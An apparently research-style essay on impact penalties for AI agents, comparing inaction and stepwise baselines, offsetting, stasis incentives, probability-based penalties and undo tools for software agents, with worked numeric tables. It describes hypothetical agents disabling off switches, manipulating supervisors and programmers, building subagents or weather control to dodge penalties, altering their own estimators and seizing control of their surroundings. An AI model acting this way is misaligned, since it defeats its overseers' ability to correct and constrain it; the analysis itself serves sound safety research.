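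The second objection is that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and the agent earns rewards along the way. Krakovna has suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. This would work in both of the small examples. The agent that rescues the vase would have no reason to put it back, because the new baseline starts with the vase off the belt, and the agent on its way to the store would still have a reason to close the door. But the more often the agent earns a reward, the more this resembles the stepwise baseline. If it earns one at every step, the two are the same, and the agent again has no reason to clean up after itself.

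The third objection is that an agent that earns points for as long as the result lasts has a reason to avoid being shut down. Earlier experiments by Krakovna and colleagues give some evidence on whether an impact penalty would counteract this. In one gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch. The versions that also counted gains did not, but they led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. None of the six versions of these two measures reliably passed both tests. Undiscounted unreachability did, but it assigns the same penalty to one broken vase as to a hundred. The agents in this test did not have the continuing reward that Lindner and colleagues criticise, which would give them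 a further reason to disable the switch.

### Which consequences to allow

Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a new baseline that allows wanted offsetting and prevents unwanted offsetting. They propose distinguishing the two with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. If designers have such a graph, they can identify the direct consequences of the goal state. The agent must not offset those but may offset everything else.

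This rule gives sensible answers in simple cases. The vase survives because it is off the belt, so its survival is a consequence of the goal and the agent must not reverse it. Opening the door is a step on the way to the store, so the agent may close it. The lower water level comes from the act of watering, not from the field being wet, so the agent may refill the reservoir. However, the rule requires a causal graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state.

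The rule also protects harmful consequences as much as good ones. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to shut down a nuclear plant and should do all it can to prevent a release of radioactivity. Suppose a leak develops because the plant has shut down. The leak is then a consequence of the goal state, so the rule would stop the agent from containing it. In another of his examples, an AI paints every car pink with tiny machines that go on replicating. Whether the replication is a consequence of the goal depends on whether the designers describe the goal as a colour or as a coat of paint.

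Yudkowsky suggests instead allowing the consequences that follow from most ways of doing the task. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice that their cars are pink, and very few lead to replicating machines. Most cures for cancer would leave more people alive and reduce hospitals' income. In the reservoir example, most ways of watering the field would use about 4 cm of water, so the penalty would not apply to those 4 cm but would still apply if the agent wasted another 20.

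Yudkowsky himself doubts that this is the right distinction, partly because of the nuclear plant example. If most ways of shutting down a plant released some radioactivity, the test would permit a typical release, but the designers want as little as possible.

The test also fails in the door example. Closing the door takes an extra step, so most of the possible sequences of actions that get to the store could leave it open, and the broken vase would then count as an ordinary consequence of going shopping. The designers could instead count what people usually do, which is to close the door, but people do this because they care about what is in the house, so this version of the test depends on human values after all. This version also can't help with a task that nobody has done before, such as curing cancer. There, "most ways" has to mean most of the plans the AI can think of, and the answer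 depends on how it sorts them, since a million slightly different designs for a replicating machine could count as a million ways or as one.

A rule based on time would need less information about values. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent should often undo temporary effects soon after causing them, as with the door. Undoing an effect much later can do severe harm, because by then other people or agents may have made decisions that rely on it. They add that unwanted offsetting may not be too bad if it happens quickly. That is hard to accept in the vase example, where the agent breaks the vase within a few steps of rescuing it.

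None of these rules separates wanted from unwanted offsetting in every case without a judgement about which consequences are good. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind the spill unless the water was special. The agent could try to offset the spill by refilling the bucket from the pool, but whether this undoes it also depends on which water people cared about.

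Krakovna did not think this makes impact measures pointless. Designers could include human preferences in the choice of variables or the weight given to each option. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general, but thought a separate impact term could make the reward easier to interpret.

### Undoing the work of software agents

Software agents often need to offset their own effects, because people want them to reverse their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that run continuously, calls undoing an agent's past decisions and their effects the "rarest capability" in such systems. Even fewer of these systems can reverse effects outside themselves, such as a payment or a deletion.

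Some recent tools return the agent's environment to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and environment together, and keeps a record of what earlier attempts revealed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) explains why the context and the environment both matter. Correcting an agent's beliefs does not reverse its past actions, and after a reversal, some of its notes may describe a state that no longer exists.

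Restoring a saved state means returning to the starting-state baseline, so it can also erase what other people have done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this by comparing three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the entire original file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit.

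When nobody else had touched the file, all three methods worked on all four test files. When someone had later edited a different paragraph, restoring the original erased that person's work every time. The second method left the file as it was, and the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. The merged file matched the inaction baseline, which is the file as it would be if the agent had done nothing and the other person had still made their edit. When the agent and the other person had edited the same line, the merge could not separate their work and left the file unchanged.

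The databases in the same study are a harder case for the inaction baseline. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. If the agent had done nothing, there would have been no table to add the row to, so the deletion matches the inaction baseline too. An impact penalty with either baseline would therefore give the agent a reason to delete the other person's data. Naiff and Goel expect this harm when an agent reverses something that others have come to rely on.

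Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose particular failures and ran them on artificial files and databases, making the edits one after another. The tests show that such losses can happen but not how often they do. They also did not involve an impact penalty, so the undoing came from the test procedure and not from an agent's incentives. In the database test, the procedure prevented the loss by checking whether the table had changed since the agent created it. If it had, the procedure did not delete the table and left the choice to a person.

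## Taking control of the surroundings so that they follow the expected course

Refilling a reservoir or undoing an edit reverses one effect of the agent's actions. Most actions also have effects that spread through the air, through markets and through the people who notice them, and an agent with an inaction baseline loses points for every difference these effects make. It could reverse the differences one at a time, or it could take control of whatever spreads them and make its surroundings follow the course they would have taken without it. Yudkowsky calls the reason to take such control a stasis incentive.

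Yudkowsky's cases involve AI systems far more capable than any that exist. In one, an AI with an impact penalty edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action after receiving its task. In another, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Such an AI might also build a weather-control system so that its later actions can't disturb the weather again.

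"Stasis" is a slightly misleading word for this, because things can still change as long as they change the way the baseline predicts. Storms still form and programmers still go to work. But if the programmers see that an AI has cured cancer, they will talk about it, publish papers and change their plans, all of which are differences from the baseline. Controlling the programmers would prevent many such differences, whereas killing people to keep the death rate constant would correct only one number.

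Yudkowsky has also described an AI sealed in a box that answers yes-or-no questions. Someone asks it whether a certain computer program will ever stop running, and seeing the answer "yes" makes them sneeze. The sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

### Four premises

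The argument behind these cases has four premises:

1. Any action disturbs some of the tracked variables.
2. Some of these disturbances grow over time.
3. The penalty depends on how far the variables are from the baseline, and the control that keeps them there adds nothing to it.
4. The agent can keep them there for less than its task is worth.

If all four are true, the agent scores higher by doing its task and controlling its surroundings than by doing the task alone or doing nothing.

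The first premise is almost certainly true if the variables are detailed enough. A computer that directs traffic, for example, makes people arrive at different times, meet different people and eventually have different children. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI.

The second premise is true of chaotic systems, in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result later. Weather is the standard example. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri, 2022) points out that even the smallest measurement errors affect an entire weather model after a few days. A disturbance caused by an agent grows in the same way as these errors.

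Chaos also makes control easier, because a small push at the right time can have a large effect. This supports the fourth premise, which sounds the least plausible. According to Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* (2022), two scientists in Japan simulated a simple chaotic system and found that tiny changes could prevent extreme events. In a later simulation, researchers steered a hurricane away from a major city by nudging the atmosphere days in advance. Doing this to real weather would be much harder.

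Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument. The gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues are too small and predictable to have produced this behaviour.

### A disturbance that doubles every day

Suppose an agent can earn 10 points for a task, but doing the task moves a tracked variable 0.001 units away from its baseline. The deviation doubles every day, so after 20 days it is 0.001 × 2²⁰, or about 1,049 units. The agent then loses 1 point for each unit.

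For 1 point, the agent can also run a control system that returns the variable to within 0.001 units of its baseline every day. The remaining error doubles before the next correction, so the deviation never exceeds 0.002 units.

| Plan | Deviation after 20 days | Task points | Control cost | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the task | 1,049 | 10 | 0 | 1,049 | −1,039 |
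| Do the task and control the variable | 0.002 | 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 8.998 |

The agent needs to refill a reservoir only once, but here it has to stay in control. If it switched the system off after 10 days, the remaining error of 0.001 units would grow to about 1 unit by day 20 and 1,049 by day 30.

Changing the scale of the penalty, μ, does not solve the problem. Without the control system, the agent does the task only if μ is below about 0.0095, and at that scale the penalty for deliberately moving the variable 1,000 units is also less than the 10 points the agent earns. With the system, the task stays worthwhile until μ reaches 4,500, because the deviation is so small.

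The designers could instead measure the deviation earlier. After 9 days, it is only about 0.5 units, so the agent scores 9.5 if it does the task without taking control of its surroundings and 9 if it takes control. But then the penalty doesn't count anything that happens from day 10 onward.

A more extreme version would count only the AI's effects over the next hour and destroy the computer within that time, leaving only a small record of the AI's answer. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure would add any safety in that case, or whether all the safety would come from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer.

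Real disturbances also eventually stop doubling. The difference between two courses of the weather stops growing once they are no more alike than the weather on two unrelated days in the same season. This limits the penalty, but the penalty can become useless if every action reaches the limit.

### Comparing probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein respond to the first two premises by counting only the changes the AI can predict. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because they ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast has a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it should count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

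Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, R, is the largest difference between the probabilities with and without the AI. R stays small for a chaotic variable because the AI can't tell which way its actions will push the variable. They regard this as a way to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

For example, suppose that the only tracked variable is whether it will rain in a certain town in three weeks. The chance of rain is 50% if the agent does nothing. It is also 50% if the agent does its task, because the task disturbs the air in ways that nobody can predict. The designers could compare the actual weather with one simulated run of the baseline, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, or they could use R. If it rains in the simulated run, the plans compare as follows:

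| Plan | Chance of rain | Expected difference from the simulated run | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Do the task | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Do the task and force rain | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do the task, control the weather and toss a coin to decide | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

With the simulated run, forcing rain is the only way to avoid the penalty. Even an agent that has done nothing has a reason to force it, because the simulation is only a guess at what would have happened. Schimpf and Fluri argue that nobody can compute such simulations properly because uncertainty accumulates over time, a problem they consider worst for simulations that start when the agent does, as the inaction baseline requires. But an agent that can't know the true baseline can still steer the world toward the simulated one.

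R penalizes forced rain but not the ordinary disturbance, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to control the weather. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid doing so, because if the agent controls the weather and lets a fair coin decide whether it rains, it has complete power over the rain and R is still 0.

This becomes a problem if controlling the weather helps with the task. An agent that delivers parcels could keep delivery days dry and make it rain on the others. If the variables leave out the delivery schedule, and a given day is equally likely to be a delivery day or not, the chance of rain on that day is still 50%. Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing distributions by general features such as averages and spread, and they acknowledge a similar risk that the distributions could look alike even though the AI has reshaped the world to suit its goal.

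Comparing probabilities works because other events obscure the agent's effect. *Does butterfly affect?* describes a chaotic system that constantly receives small random disturbances, and then adds one more, the butterfly. The butterfly's effect on the range of possible outcomes is typically too small to distinguish from the effects of the other disturbances.

In the doubling example, suppose that other events move the variable by about 1 unit on the first day, 1,000 times as much as the agent does. After 20 days, the variable's possible values spread over more than a million units. The agent's action shifts them all by 1,049 units, or about 0.1% of that spread.

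The difference between the two comparisons corresponds to a dispute in philosophy. According to *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the butterfly effect combines two relations that people usually think are incompatible. The tornado would not have happened without the butterfly, but the butterfly does not change the probability of a tornado. Accounts of causation disagree about such cases, and the paper concludes that whether the butterfly "causes" the tornado has no definite answer. If that is right, designers cannot choose a comparison by working out what the agent really caused. They have to decide which kind of effect to hold it responsible for.

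Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities for agents trained by reinforcement learning, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

### Effects that the agent can predict

Comparing probabilities helps much less when the agent can predict its effects. In the Florida example, the AI could not have known that a sneeze would prevent a hurricane. But suppose the answer to the question also proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy, and the AI can foresee all of this. The answer then changes the probabilities of many outcomes. Refusing to answer might change them too, because the researchers would learn that the question was important. In Yudkowsky's own version, an AI's answer will predictably lead a researcher to break up with their partner, and the AI then goes to great lengths to bring the couple back together.

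Armstrong has argued that an AI would do nothing if it could predict such an effect on even one tracked variable. This only works if doing nothing is a neutral choice, and it isn't when people are waiting for an answer. One proposal is to have a random event occasionally replace the AI's answer with a blank, and to use that blank as the baseline. People would then react the same way to a deliberate blank as to a random one, so the AI would always have an option with no penalty.

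The breakfast example also depends on what the AI knows. In *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan describes a version in which apricots will lead the voter to choose Alice and biscuits will lead them to choose Bob. The voter would have eaten apricots without the AI but prefers biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein's reasoning seems to favour the biscuits, but Filan is not so sure. An agent that decides many close calls could greatly influence important features of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein's argument is convincing when the agent swings the election by accident but much weaker when it knows which candidate each breakfast will elect.

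As agents become better at predicting, they will know more often. Lindner and colleagues do not recommend making them worse at predicting, because an agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid harmful ones.

### The side effects of control

The third premise is weaker when the penalty tracks many variables, because an agent can hardly build a weather-control system without changing anything else. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on this. They argue that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of the variables if there were enough different ones, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the brightness of the night at the South Pole.

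In the doubling example, suppose that building the control system moves 20 other tracked variables by 1 unit each. If the penalty is the sum of all deviations, control now scores about −11 and the agent does nothing. If the penalty is the largest single deviation, control scores 8 and is still the best plan. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum is stricter because it covers the probabilities of whole combinations of values, and a predictable change to any one variable produces a different combination.

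The cap on the task reward also helps, because the designers don't have to detect every form of control. They only have to make sure that any project large enough to control the surroundings incurs a penalty above the cap, while some useful plan incurs a penalty below it. Doing both is hard, because each extra variable that might reveal the control system is another that ordinary actions can disturb.

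Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and then set the variables to any values it liked. They therefore intend the penalty to stop the AI before it makes sweeping changes. A penalty that applies only at the end would miss a takeover if the AI put everything back afterward.

Armstrong has suggested basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that restoring the variables later does not reduce it. But if an AI does anything useful, the world may be very different in a hundred million years even if all goes well. The largest deviation would then be huge whatever the AI did. Giving less weight to distant times would solve this, but it would also reduce the penalty for harm that takes a long time to appear.

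### Agents that do nothing

Lindner and colleagues expect a different result, which they call an inaction incentive, in chaotic surroundings. If ordinary actions lead to large deviations, the agent does nothing unless the scale of the penalty is very small, and at that scale the penalty may no longer prevent harmful side effects. The problem is worst when the surroundings are sensitive to actions that the agent needs for many tasks, such as moving around. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, cause large deviations, the penalty can prevent them without making the agent useless.

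According to Lindner and colleagues, broader variables help only partly. Chaos can still affect them, as when a small disturbance changes the weather over a whole region. An advanced system might also change how it represents the world to predict it better, and the designers would then lose control over how detailed the variables are.

The same penalty can create both the inaction incentive and the stasis incentive. An agent does best by doing nothing if it can't control its surroundings, and by acting and keeping control if it can control them easily. In the doubling example, an agent without the control system does nothing at any μ above 0.0095. If it gains access to the system, it does the task and controls the variable under the same penalty.

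Tests on a weak agent could therefore mislead its designers, who would find it too cautious and would probably reduce μ to make it useful. But once the agent could use the control system, it would have a reason to do so at any μ between about 0.001 and 4,500.

### Preparing for later tasks

An agent that expects several tasks can also gain by changing its surroundings early, so that its later actions make less difference. In another version of Yudkowsky's pink-car example, the tiny machines in the paint quietly set up a weather-control system. The first round of painting still disturbs the weather, but later rounds do not.

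Suppose an agent has five tasks worth 10 points each, and its designers use the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty of 12 points each time the agent disturbs the weather. Without weather control, the agent would score −2 on each task, so it does none of them. If it builds a weather-control system during the first task, it scores −2 on that task and 10 on each of the other four, for a total of 38. The later tasks incur no penalty because the system is part of the baseline by then and keeps the weather the same whether or not the agent acts. An agent that considered only one task at a time would not build the system, because the first task would still score −2.

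The agent could also influence which tasks it receives. In *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, Filan describes a system that gets one task a day. One evening, it predicts that its supervisor will ask it to start an ice age the next day. It can do nothing or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. Refusing to start the ice age would earn it nothing, while setting the table would earn a reward with almost no penalty.

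Filan believed every published method would fail this test in its default form, but in the comments he withdrew part of his argument about the stepwise baseline. In both simulations that this baseline uses, the agent stops acting, so the ice age doesn't happen and manipulating the supervisor doesn't reduce the penalty for that evening. But an agent that adds up its rewards over several days could still gain by getting an easier task.

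The agent might also build another agent. Armstrong notes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that all current versions of the stepwise baseline never penalize the null action. The agent can therefore build a subagent, do nothing from then on and avoid any further penalty, whatever the subagent does. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he argues that this strategy defeats every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline. The strategy does not work with the inaction baseline if the measure doesn't refer to the agent itself, because the subagent's effects still count as differences from a world in which the agent never acted.

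But as with the vase on the belt, the agent receives the penalty for the subagent's delayed effects when it builds the subagent. It gains only if the simulation misses some of the harm or gives it too little weight. With the discounting that Krakovna and colleagues use, a subagent that waits 500 steps before causing damage would incur less than 1% of the full penalty.

### A second agent that would have done the same

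Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing that two agents can each have almost no impact by this kind of measure while having a large impact together. Suppose two agents have to drain a reservoir containing 100 cm of water. Each normally drains 50 cm, but if one stops, the other drains the rest. The inaction baseline for each agent is an empty reservoir, because the other agent would have finished the job. The reservoir ends up empty, so neither agent receives a penalty.

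An agent could create this situation for itself by building a backup agent during its first task. If the designers start a new baseline for each task, the second task's baseline includes the backup, and both agents can act without penalty. The designers could prevent this by making the agent count the effects of its first task on its later ones. But an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks also has a reason to control the weather or steer its programmers toward easier tasks. An inaction baseline that starts before the first task would avoid the backup problem, because the backup would not exist in that baseline, but it would not help if someone else had built the backup.

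The penalty can also weaken if another agent would cause a disaster while the first did nothing. Schimpf and Fluri consider the future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues, which gives an agent extra reward for staying able to do tasks that it could also have done if it had been idle from the start. Suppose that a second AI would destroy the Earth if the first did nothing. Almost no tasks would be possible in that idle baseline, so the extra reward would fall to zero. The first agent would then lose none of this reward by causing damage itself, even if it had stopped the second AI. Schimpf and Fluri present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

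Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist or what they do. Each of the two agents at the reservoir would then measure its impact against a world in which the other was switched off. The reservoir would be full in that world, so draining it would count as an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this as a patch for one problem and do not claim that it rules out others.

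Armstrong and Levinstein also propose using the same idea to let low-impact AIs do something important. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, calculates the first coordinate and considers only worlds in which the other AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so Alice's answer has little impact. Bob calculates the second coordinate in the same way. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The plan works only if neither AI can observe the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other, each would have to explain away the evidence that the other was on, and they expect that the robots' behaviour would become undefined.

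## Large changes in what the measure leaves out

In the reservoir example, the agent can reduce its penalty to 0 by watering the field and importing 4 cm of water from the neighbouring valley, whose level the designers did not track. The agent has a reason to take this water only because of the penalty. Without the penalty, it would score 10 by watering the field and 9.6 by also importing water.

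The designers could also track the valley's water. Suppose each imported centimetre lowers it by 1 cm, and the agent loses 1 point for each centimetre of difference there too. Importing then only moves the loss from one tracked variable to another, and the agent loses another 0.1 point per centimetre imported. Watering alone scores 6 points, while watering and importing scores 5.6.

But suppose there is also groundwater that nobody tracks, and the agent can pump it into the reservoir for 0.5 points per centimetre:

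| Plan | Score if only the reservoir is tracked | Score if the valley is tracked too |
|---|---|---|
| Water the field | 6 | 6 |
| Water and import 4 cm from the valley | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Water and pump 4 cm of groundwater | 8 | 8 |

If the penalty measures the valley but not the groundwater, the agent protects the valley by draining the groundwater. It would pump whenever pumping loses it less than 1 point per centimetre, and a larger μ can raise that limit. The limit doesn't depend on how much people need the water. The valley might refill every spring, while the groundwater might take centuries.

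The agent's choice also depends on how deviation is measured. If the designers penalize the largest deviation instead of the sum, and there is no groundwater, the agent imports 2 cm. Both levels then fall by 2 cm, the penalty is 2 instead of 4, and the score is 7.8.

### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein would make the list of measured variables so long and varied that the agent could not find a large change the list misses. They suggest including the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For a superintelligent AI, they think designers would need millions, if not billions, of such variables.

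The tracked variables divide all possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every tracked variable has the same value in both, with continuous quantities such as air pressure rounded into bands. The designers want to compare the case where the AI runs with the case where it doesn't, but a fully described world is possible in only one of them. A cell can contain worlds with and without a running AI, so it can have a probability in both cases.

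Armstrong and Levinstein expect this kind of penalty to become harder to evade as the list of variables grows, because the number of cells grows exponentially and the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. With 300 yes-or-no variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The designers also don't need to define the variables perfectly. For example, they could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. Without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but the variable would still have a value that the AI could disturb.

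The number of cells may be the wrong thing to count, though. Suppose an agent has 10 independent actions, and each one shifts the tracked variables in proportion to how far the agent takes it. If there are 9 tracked variables, some combination of the 10 actions always leaves all 9 unchanged. With 10 or more variables, there is usually no such combination. In this model, the list of tracked variables has to be at least as long as the number of independent actions, which is larger for a more capable agent. The model may overstate what the agent can do, because the combination that cancels out may be too extreme or require too many resources to carry out.

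Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values it liked, so they want the penalty to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful. The penalty then has to respond to the first steps toward power, which may be small. For example, the designers track electricity use only for a whole county, so the effect of a modest purchase of extra computers could be too small to notice among normal variation.

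### Comparing the cells one at a time

Armstrong and Levinstein offer this formula for the penalty:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is the list of values that the tracked variables take in world w, and X is again the arrival of the signal that turns the AI on. R is the largest difference, over all combinations of values, between a combination's probability with the signal and its probability without it.

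The formula has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Suppose 100 of the tracked variables behave like fair coins whether or not the AI is on, and one more variable is whether the country's power grid works. The grid always works without the AI and always fails with it.

Without the AI, 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are equally likely, and the grid works in all of them. With the AI, a different 2¹⁰⁰ are equally likely, and the grid has failed in all of them. Each combination has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one case and 0 in the other, so R is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the designers had tracked only the grid, R would have been 1.

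The formula looks strict because a predictable change to one variable produces a different combination of values. But R can never exceed the probability of the most likely combination, and each additional variable that behaves like a coin flip halves that probability. Many of the suggested variables, such as air pressure and stock prices, are hard to predict. A list of billions could therefore make R tiny for almost any plan, and the designers could not fix this by choosing a huge μ unless they knew how unpredictable the whole list was.

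Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work. One candidate is total variation distance, the largest gap for any set of combinations rather than for a single one. In the grid example it equals 1, its highest possible value. However, it can also get very close to 1 when nothing important has happened. Suppose the AI shifts each of a million independent yes-or-no variables from a 50% chance to 50.1%. The total variation distance is then about 0.68. With 100 million such variables it is almost exactly 1, and the AI could then also crash the grid without noticeably increasing its penalty.

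Comparing each variable separately would give sensible answers in both examples, since the grid's probability changes by 100 percentage points and the others by at most 0.1. But it would miss some harmful plans, those that change only how the variables are related.

The parcel-delivery agent that keeps delivery days dry has a plan that no comparison can detect. Suppose each day would have had a 50% chance of rain, independently of the others, and a coin toss decides whether parcels go out. Every pattern of wet and dry days is then as likely with the agent as without it, so R, total variation distance and any other measure of the difference between the two distributions are all 0.

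If the designers also track the delivery schedule, the penalty reflects the agent's control of the rain. Without the agent, each of the four combinations of rain and delivery has a 25% chance each day. With the agent, two of them have a 50% chance and the other two never happen, so R for a single day is 0.25. But the designers would have to know about the schedule, and an agent that timed the rain for a purpose unrelated to deliveries would still have a penalty of 0.

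### Doing without a list, and leaving things out on purpose

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals needs no list of variables. It counts an AI as having a low impact if nobody could later tell whether it had been on, just as a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record remains probably had little impact. To measure this, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that receives randomly chosen pieces of data about the world, perhaps 50 years later. The measure is the share of the data the reasoner needs before the evidence favours "on" or "off" by ten to one. An AI that has reshaped the world will have left traces everywhere, so the reasoner will need only a small share.

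The formula as written gives that share, which rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so the designers would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty. The proposal also uses the number of traces as a proxy for importance, but repainting every car would leave far more traces than wiping out an obscure species of frog. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an ideal reasoner with access to all the data might always detect the AI, however careful it was.

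Some omissions are deliberate, because an AI penalized for every effect can't tell anyone anything useful. The simplest exception is for the AI's message. If the AI is off, a backup system sends a random message, and the penalty compares only worlds in which people received the same message, so the message's consequences cancel out. The penalty still blocks the AI's other routes to influence, but it doesn't cover the message, which can be very dangerous.

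A narrower exception covers only the result that people want. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. People announce that the advice was good if the chosen stock beats all the others, which a random choice would do one time in a thousand. The penalty then compares a world in which the AI's choice won with a world in which a random choice won by luck. If the AI did anything more than pick the winner, the penalty would count the resulting difference between the worlds. This design is more careful than exempting the whole message, but it relies on luck being able to produce the result, and a random message has practically no chance of describing a cure for cancer.

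### Penalties that reach their maximum

A penalty can also stop working when it is already at its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein want R to have no ceiling, so that no capped task reward can make up for a drastic change. But their formula gives a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. This ceiling is a problem if ordinary plans come near it as well as drastic ones. If only drastic plans do, the designers can choose a μ that makes those plans worse than doing nothing.

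Yudkowsky gives the example of a penalty that counts a variable as changed if the agent has any causal influence on it. Every action eventually influences everything, so every action has the maximum impact. A penalty based on distance can have the same problem because small disturbances grow chaotically. If any action will rearrange the whole atmosphere, the agent incurs no extra penalty for rearranging it to suit itself.

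Suppose a careful plan earns 9 points, a plan that steers a storm earns 10, and both incur the same maximum penalty, while doing nothing scores 0. If the penalty is 5, the agent steers the storm, because that plan scores 5 and the careful plan scores 4. If the penalty is 20, both plans score below 0 and the agent does nothing. No size of penalty makes the careful plan score highest, so the designers can only choose between an idle agent and one that behaves as if it had no penalty.

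This fault could stay hidden during testing. An agent with a simple model of the world may treat most things as unaffected by its actions, so careless plans get a higher penalty than careful ones. If the agent later learns a more detailed model in which everything affects everything, every plan gets the maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer restrains the agent.

Counting only foreseeable effects avoids the problem with the weather, but Yudkowsky worries that it might allow an AI to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. That depends on which variables are measured. If they include the total number of poisonings, the AI can predict a rise without knowing who the victims will be.

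A penalty with no upper limit can fail in the opposite way. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed formula with a denominator that could get very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated saturation in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could push it back afterward.

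Even after the careful push, the agent can't return exactly to the baseline state, because putting the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both pushes are therefore irreversible and receive the maximum unreachability penalty of 1, so the penalty doesn't offset the points the longer route loses for its extra moves.

The unreachability agent scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty, and none of the eight scales that the researchers tried fixed this. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility, which give a larger penalty when the agent loses more options, came close to the best possible score. An agent making an omelette under the unreachability penalty would reach the maximum penalty when it broke the first egg, and could then wreck the kitchen without any further penalty.

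### Effects that the agent does not estimate

The AI calculates R from its own probabilities, so an effect counts only if the AI expects it. The gridworld agents had a similar limitation. Krakovna and colleagues had them learn from experience which states could be reached from which others, starting from the assumption that no state could be reached from any other. An agent that destroyed an option it had never discovered would have received no penalty for doing so. Agents have little left to discover in a tiny world after 10,000 practice episodes, but much more would remain undiscovered in a real environment.

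The formula can give an agent a reason to avoid learning what its action will do. Suppose an action will either bring rain or prevent it, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. The chance of rain without the action is 50%, so R is 0. If the agent ran a detailed forecast first and learned which effect its action would have, the chance of rain with the action would become 100% or 0%, and R would be 0.5 either way. An agent that calculates R from what it knows at the time does better by skipping the forecast, whereas a careful person would want to run it. This example is hypothetical, but the effect occurs because the formula takes an absolute value, so opposite possibilities cancel only while the agent can't tell which one will happen.

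Armstrong and Levinstein themselves raise a related problem, which is that an AI that can modify itself might change the part that estimates probabilities. They aren't fully reassured by the reply that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. If the designers had defined the estimates as the output of a certain box, the AI could change the box. Even if the estimator stayed the same, a change to how the AI prepares its inputs could change what R means.

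### What happens to attributes outside the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about things like the valley. In its model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and people's utility rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the agent a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy to its maximum.

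If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

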